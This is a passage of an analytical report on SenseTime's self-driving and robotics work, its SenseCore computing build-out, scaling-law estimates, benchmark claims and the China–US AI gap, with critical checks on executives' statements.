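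SenseAuto was slower. In 2024 Wang called getting end-to-end models into cars by 2025 a battle with "no plan B", and Dongfeng Motor was due to receive UniAD in the last quarter of that year. SenseAuto and Dongfeng unveiled their production system on 4 February 2026. Gasgoo's *SenseAuto and Dongfeng Unveil Industry's First Generative Intelligent Driving System* (2026) reports that it handled tunnel exits and crowded junctions in Wuhan, but gives no accident or takeover rates. Dongfeng had yet to use the system in its cars.

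### From cars to people wearing sensors

ACE Robotics was founded in July 2025, the month of Zhang's interview. By December, Wang was describing a different source of data. In his "human-centred" approach, people wear sensors that record touch and force as well as images while they cook, clean and handle objects. A world model learns from the recordings, and engineers then adapt it to different robots.

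Robots can't learn to handle objects from road data, because driving is mostly about avoiding contact. Liu Chunxiao, ACE's vice-president of research and development, told Mosu Space, a Shanghai AI hub, in August 2026 that driving researchers study how not to collide, while robot researchers study how to collide better. Wang made a similar point about video in general, telling KrASIA that a robot relying on vision alone might dance but would still struggle to move a bottle or tighten a screw.

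When KrASIA's interviewer asked what carries over from SenseTime's earlier work, Wang named its development methods, its safety standards and software modules from its city-camera platform, but not road footage. So the move from cars to robots makes sense in terms of what SenseTime's engineers learned, but the cars do not supply the data that robots need most.

In these interviews, Wang's main criticism was of vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. He said they rely too much on internet data and on data from a particular robot. A model trained on one body won't work in another, he said, just as people and dogs can't share a brain. He wants the world model to hold the shared knowledge and a separate layer to control each body.

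That division is reasonable, since a cup weighs the same whoever lifts it, but a claw and a five-fingered hand have to grip it differently. ACE has been less strict in practice. In June 2026 it released ACE-Ego, which Gasgoo's *ACE ROBOTICS Teams Up With CUHK to Open-source New Model ACE-Ego* (2026) describes as a "one-brain, multi-type" VLA model. It succeeded in 72.8% of attempts on a tabletop test for humanoid robots. Wang may have meant only that VLA models are not enough alone, but ACE clearly still finds them useful.

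The human-centred approach also needs far more data than anyone has. Wang told Reuters in August 2026 that the whole industry had collected roughly 100,000 hours, and that ACE expected to collect tens of millions within two years by putting lightweight sensors on production-line workers, according to Gulf Times' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026). The target is more realistic than it sounds, since 2,500 people each recording eight hours a day, 250 days a year, could produce ten million hours in two years.

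If the 1% estimate for driving applied here, only 100,000 of ten million hours would be useful. ACE accepts that volume isn't enough. Under its "Information-Density Law", data are valuable if they contain information that could change the outcome of an action, and its highest grade of data includes touch, force and recovery from failure. Tao Dacheng, ACE's chief scientist, told reporters in July 2026 that the main bottleneck was a shortage of high-quality interaction data that could feed back into models, as Zhu (2026) reported in *WAIC大咖说*.

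### What ACE has released

ACE's main product is Kairos, a world model with the same Chinese name as SenseAuto's Kaiwu. Version 3.1, from July 2026, simulates several possible actions, ranks them by likely success and cost, and sends the best to the robot. In one test it failed to pick something up with three fingers, then succeeded with four. ACE says the 8-billion-parameter model responds in 125 milliseconds on a chip small enough for a robot. Phoenix reports that this makes it 52 times as efficient as a version of Nvidia's Cosmos 3, which takes 648 milliseconds, but the two response times differ by a factor of about five.

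In July, ACE also released ACE-Data-0, a set of household recordings. Puffin-World, developed with Nanyang Technological University, followed in September. Luo (2026), in *大晓机器人、南洋理工大学发布统一多模态世界模型Puffin-World*, reports that it predicts what a camera will show after a robot moves. DoNews reports that at the end of October the same partners released Mundo, which turns a few flat images into a 3D space with simulated collisions.

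ACE-Brain-0.6, released on 19 October, is the most interesting model for Wang's argument. It finds objects in images and the places where a robot can touch them. TechNode's *SenseTime co-founder's ACE Robotics releases model for robot spatial perception* (2026) reports that ACE built it by further training Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B on about a million examples. ACE-Brain-0.6 averaged 74.53 on seven public tests, against 73.68 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a test based on real robot scenes, it scored 94.13 against Astra's 91.10.

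ACE's small specialised model beat a leading general one, which is a good result and supports Wang's view that specially collected data help. But the margins are narrow, and the model owes much of its ability to the general model it is built on. Finding a handle in a picture is also easier than turning it. Gasgoo's *ACE Robotics Unveils ACE-CaP-0, Completing Fine-Grained Tasks in Minutes* (2026) reports that in November ACE went on to study how general-purpose models could develop and check robot skills on their own. If that works well, progress in software could help robots more than Wang's argument allows.

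Wang expects a "ChatGPT moment" for robots by the end of 2027, and broad commercial use four to five years after that. ACE plans to put its system in 1,000 shops within a year. Wang told Chen and Deng (2026), in *China's robot firms' lament*, that robots currently work in too few real settings, which are the source of their data. Companies won't install many robots until they are useful, but robots need this data to become useful.

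### Wang on safe deployment

Wang's main way to reduce the danger of testing cars on real roads is to simulate hazards. He also said in 2024 that hand-written rules must serve as a fallback at first, and that stronger models would need fewer of them. The system planned with Dongfeng kept a layer of rules beneath the learned layer. SenseAuto's design leaves out lidar, which measures distance with lasers, partly to save money. Wang argued that camera-based perception improves with more training data and can make up for the missing lidar, but the car still loses an independent check on what its cameras miss.

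Wang favours "white box" delivery, in which carmakers can learn how a system works and where its limits are, because, he said, carmakers who understand the technology contribute better data and help to improve it. This could also improve safety, since carmakers can test for weaknesses they know about. A neural network's decisions are still hard to explain, but UniAD's intermediate outputs help engineers check whether the system missed a cyclist or detected the cyclist and planned badly.

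In April 2025, Wang told Xinmin Evening News that SenseAuto's systems processed about 80% of tasks in the car and the rest in the cloud, which he said kept responses fast and reliable and protected privacy. Local processing does help with all three, especially when a car loses its connection. But the privacy benefit depends on what data the cloud tasks involve, and their share of the data may differ from their share of tasks.

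The model in the car is also weaker than the one in the data centre. Wang told 42HOW that some ability is inevitably lost in distillation, and that the priority is to preserve basic functions. A good result for the large model in Kaiwu is therefore not enough to show that the small one is safe, so SenseAuto has to test it separately.

For household robots, Wang said at T-EDGE that society must first settle questions of physical safety, trust and accountability for accidents. In zhangxinyue's report of the talk, Wang does not propose who should be liable when a robot injures someone.

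## Computing power and the comparison with the United States

SenseAuto has to train a large model in a data centre before it can distil a small one for a car. SenseTime has its own computing infrastructure for this, called SenseCore.

### How SenseTime came to build SenseCore

SenseTime began spending on SenseCore in 2018 because it couldn't rent the computing power it needed. In the Shanghai government's *SenseTime eyes explosive GAI growth*, Sheng Shiwei, who runs the office of SenseTime's board secretary, said that only companies like SenseTime then needed to train large models, and that the market offered no large group of connected chips for AI. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips must constantly exchange results during training. Zhang's 2025 interview with Wang gives the same reason for the spending.

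SenseTime began spending on its computing centre in Shanghai in 2018, and Zhang and KrASIA both date the centre to that year. The data centre in Lingang opened in 2022, after about 18 months of construction. Its first phase cost RMB5.6 billion, more than the company's revenue in any year from 2021 to 2025.

At the SenseNova launch in April 2023, SenseTime said SenseCore had 27,000 GPUs (chips that do many calculations at once) and a total computing power of 5,000 petaFLOPS, or 5 × 10^18 operations per second. The company did not state the precision (how many bits the chips use for each number), and the same chip can be many times faster at low precision than at high. The total averages 185 trillion operations per second per chip. Nvidia's V100 and A100, two common data-centre chips of the time, reach about 125 and 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers, so the total was probably a 16-bit figure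 for a mixture of older and newer chips.

By 2024 SenseCore had over 45,000 GPUs and 12,000 petaFLOPS, according to KrASIA. *AI 2.0 领军，“1+X”聚焦生成式 AI* (2025), a report by the broker Huatai Research, gives 20,000 petaFLOPS for August 2024 and an expected 25,000 by the end of that year. These later totals include computers that SenseTime manages for other owners, a business it moved towards in 2024 to buy less equipment itself. SenseTime's own Lingang centre had 9,400 petaFLOPS.

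### One base, many industries

SenseTime calls its business structure "1+X". The 1 is its computing infrastructure and large models, and the X is the industries that use them, such as cars. Wang told Zhang that many people had advised the company early on to pick one industry, because that would make money sooner. SenseTime refused, he said, because different industries drive AI at different times.

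This makes economic sense, because a data centre costs about the same whether one business uses it or ten, and an idle chip still loses value. SenseTime also sells computing power to outsiders. SenseTime (2023) reported that SenseCore had over 40 core clients by May 2023, more than ten of them for large models. Huatai ranks the company third in China's market for rented generative-AI infrastructure in the second half of 2023, with a 15.4% share.

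But the businesses also compete for the same chips. KrASIA reported in 2024 that SenseAuto had enough computing power to develop its models with almost no restriction, though such access is harder to promise when customers are already using the machines.

### What it takes to train a model

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to change the parameters.

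Wang said in April 2023 that SenseChat had more than 100 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI firm SenseTime releases ChatGPT challenger that gives medical advice* (2023). Suppose that SenseTime trained a model of exactly that size on 2 trillion tokens:

1. The training needs 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 operations.
2. SenseCore's 2023 peak was 5 × 10^18 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of the peak, or 2 × 10^18.
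3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 600,000 seconds, or about seven days.

A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 19 months on the same machines. These figures are illustrative because the number of tokens and the 40% are assumptions, and the numerical precision used for the peak figure is unknown.

They also assume that SenseTime could use every chip for one model, which it couldn't. In May 2024, the largest cluster it could connect had 10,000 GPUs, according to the Shanghai government's *SenseTime achieving more quantum AI leaps* (2024). At that year's average speed per chip, the smaller run would take 13 days on such a cluster and the larger one about three years. The company had shown that it could train for over 30 days without a break and restart within 30 minutes of a failure, which happens often with thousands of chips.

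A mixture-of-experts model takes less computation to train than a dense model of the same size, because each token uses only some of the parameters. Sun (2024) reported in *SenseTime Unveils Upgraded SenseNova 5.5 Large Model, China's Answer to GPT-4o* that SenseNova 5.5 had 600 billion parameters. If SenseTime trained it on 10 trillion tokens, roughly the amount it used for version 5.0, training would take 3.6 × 10^25 operations if every token used all the parameters, or a tenth as many if each token used a tenth of them.

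### The scaling law as a reason to spend

SenseTime has used the scaling law to justify this investment. In its Chinese announcement of SenseNova 5.0, SenseTime called the scaling law the most basic law of AI development and said the company was looking for the best mixture of training data and building a system to judge data quality. A year earlier, in SenseTime's Chinese launch release, Xu Li predicted that parameters would grow exponentially and multimodal models would bring in far more data, and that demand for computing power was therefore bound to surge.

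DeepMind researchers gave the law a well-known form in 2022, in their work on a language model called Chinchilla:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*L* is the average prediction error per token. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The numbers depend on the data and the design, so SenseNova's would differ.

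The formula gives an error of about 1.91 for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. Doubling the parameters alone lowers it to 1.90. Doubling the data as well, which takes four times the original compute, lowers it to 1.87. With only 2 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would not get below 1.84.

Xu Li described this problem at WAIC in July 2025. In *A Decade of AI Evolution* (Xu Li, 2025), he said that computing power is now growing much faster than people write new material, and that natural-language data might run out by 2027 or 2028. SenseTime's remedy was to make more use of images and video. He reported that training on long chains of reasoning that combine pictures and text had also made the company's model better at text alone.

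The scaling law is more useful for deciding how to use computing power than for predicting what a model can do. Lowering the loss from 1.91 to 1.87 raises the typical probability of the right token from 14.8% to 15.4%, but the formula doesn't show whether that is enough for a model to pass an exam or drive a car. It also treats all tokens alike, while SenseTime was working to choose better ones.

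### Wang on American AI

Wang's public comparisons with the United States are mostly about driving, and he does not seem to have publicly compared SenseNova with American language models. He told Xinmin Evening News in April 2025 that UniAD, which he dated to 2022, is a one-stage end-to-end design like Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Zhang reports that SenseTime proposed end-to-end driving in 2016 and that Tesla announced its own move only in September 2023. KrASIA dates SenseTime's work with Honda to 2017 and Elon Musk's announcement to May 2023.

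Either way, SenseTime was years ahead of Tesla's announcement, but having an idea early is not worth much in itself. A neural network at Carnegie Mellon University was already steering a van from camera images in the late 1980s. In early 2025, 42HOW judged that SenseAuto was somewhat behind the industry's leaders in mass production. Wang replied that some of the systems other companies call end-to-end have two stages and still contain hand-written rules. His point about the label is fair, but a driver would care more about how well the car drives. His other favourite comparison is with DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so this doesn't show how China ranks against the United States.

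He has made bolder claims about robots. In August 2026 he told Phoenix that the simpler structure of ACE's world model made it more than seventy times as fast as Nvidia's Cosmos. That is a bigger lead than the doubtful 52-fold one reported in July. Neither figure measures how accurately the models predict the world.

On 25 November 2026, at a developers' conference held by the robot maker EngineAI, Wang credited an American model, OpenAI's Astra, with a breakthrough in his own field. He said that the biggest obstacle to using robots widely had until recently been the choice of technical route, especially how to make a robot's "brain" cope with new situations, and that Astra had begun to change this within two months. With such a model, a robot can explore an unfamiliar body, place or task by itself and learn from a few examples, so developers no longer need to collect large amounts of data.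 The speech appears in 金融界's *大晓机器人董事长王晓刚：具身智能“GPT时刻”将至* (2026) ("The 'GPT moment' for embodied AI is coming").

This is a large concession, because only three months earlier he had named a huge volume of data as one of two conditions for a "ChatGPT moment" in robotics. If he is now right, a general model can supply much of what he had expected to get from recordings of the physical world, although OpenAI may have used such recordings to train Astra. He now expects rapid progress within a few months to a year. He also described four roles in the robot industry and gave the first to companies like OpenAI that have general models of a trillion parameters.

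### SenseTime's benchmark claims

In April 2024, SenseTime claimed that SenseNova 5.0 matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on mainstream objective tests. At WAIC that July, Wang's colleague Xu Li said that version 5.5 had outperformed the newer GPT-4o on five of eight key measures (Cao and Jiang, 2024, *China's AI competition deepens as SenseTime, Alibaba claim progress at AI show*). In 2025, SenseTime announced that SenseNova V6.5 Pro had come first on a multimodal leaderboard with a score of 82.2, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.

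Xu Li's figures and the 2025 leaderboard both came from OpenCompass, a testing platform run by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its multimodal academic leaderboard combines well-known public sets of questions about images. For multiple-choice questions it uses CircularEval, which repeats each question with the options in a different order and gives credit only if the model is right every time. A model that guesses at random among four options would pass an ordinary question 25% of the time, but all four versions only 0.4% of the time. Another language model can grade answers that are harder to mark automatically.

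OpenCompass has a sensible way to guard against lucky guesses, but it guards less well against prior exposure to the questions, because developers can study public ones or accidentally include them in the training data. The laboratory had also developed INTERN 2.5 and UniAD with SenseTime, so it is not completely independent of the company, though this is no evidence that it favoured SenseNova.

A model can also win on five of eight measures and still have a lower average score. If it leads by one point on those five and trails by ten on the other three, it is about three points behind on average. HKU Business School's *Assessing Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese Contexts* cites research showing that models can answer some image questions from the text alone. A high score on such questions would be weak evidence that a model could understand what is happening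 on a busy street.

Grace Shao, who runs a communications consultancy for technology companies, attended the same 2024 conference as Xu Li and was disappointed. In *A trip to Shanghai’s AI mega-conference* (2024), she recalled that most of the applications on display resembled ChatGPT and that one image generator gave a baby bright fuchsia skin. She agreed with Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, that China was at least two years behind in generative AI.

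The baby came from another company's product, and a few bad demonstrations aren't enough to judge how good SenseNova was. Shao's main argument was that Chinese developers lacked chips and could train only on data from inside China's censored internet. The point about chips was strong, but the one about data was weaker, since a developer can obtain foreign text without letting the public read it, and SenseTime was already generating some of its own.

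### Chinese and American models in 2026

Tsai's estimate of two years now looks too pessimistic. In August 2026, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third on the Vals Index, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, and it costs much less to run than the leading American models. Shao had also predicted that China and the rest of the world would develop separate AI ecosystems, but Alibaba's open Qwen models have nearly a billion downloads and a large following abroad.

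The strongest public models in December 2026 are still American, and the best open Chinese ones are some months behind. Zhang Weilan (2026) interviewed Jiang Lei, chief scientist of a state-backed humanoid robot centre in Shanghai, in *China’s humanoid robot makers eye global expansion*. Jiang thought China led in robot manufacturing, datasets and training grounds, but that the United States kept its advantage in large foundation models and computing.

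SenseNova is harder to place because independent results for its 2026 models are scarce. Models from Moonshot and Alibaba are now the usual examples of Chinese models that compete with American ones. SenseTime's early start with computing power gave it a good business renting out that power, but evidently did not make SenseNova the obvious national leader.

### Chips and the tenfold gap

In May 2024, Xu Bing estimated that American leaders had about ten times the computing resources available in Asia. In the interview in Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese AI pioneer highlights local chipmakers’ rapid AI progress*, he said that some people thought China was one year behind and others three, and that the disadvantage in computing power would not be permanent. "Compute is a commodity," he said. The article's subheading says the gap should close within one to three years, but Xu made no such forecast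 in the interview. That month, Caixin's *Investment Key to China Closing AI Gap With U.S., SenseTime Executive Says* (2024) reported his view that heavy investment could narrow the gap.

His forecast has no date, so it can't yet be proved wrong. But anyone can buy a commodity at the market price, and American export controls are meant to stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips. Two years later, Chinese developers told Alvin Wang Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. He concluded in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that China's most advanced models still depend largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, which developers access through partners abroad. Adapting models to Chinese chips also takes up engineers' time.

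Huawei has responded by connecting more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 of them into one system. Graylin considers this approach expensive but workable for training, and much less effective at lowering the cost of running a finished model.

SenseTime is trying something similar with several suppliers. At WAIC in July 2026, it launched the "Galaxy Plan" with nearly 20 Chinese chip companies to build five clusters of 10,000 chips each, according to *WAIC 2026 showcases AI's growing real-world applications* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026). The plan also includes adapting models to the chips, which may be the harder part if each supplier has its own software.

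If each chip reaches 0.5 petaFLOPS, about half the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's H100, one cluster would have 5,000 petaFLOPS, as much as all of SenseCore had in April 2023. It would need the same 19 months for a run of 10^26 operations. All five clusters together could finish the run in under four months, but only if SenseTime could make them work as one machine.

Better algorithms could make up for part of the tenfold gap. Ho and colleagues estimated in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the computing power could match today's leading model in ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years if it had equally good algorithms. This is within the one to three years that Xu Bing mentioned.

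This condition is hard to meet, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use computing power. SenseTime has to divide its computing power between its own researchers and the customers who pay for SenseCore.
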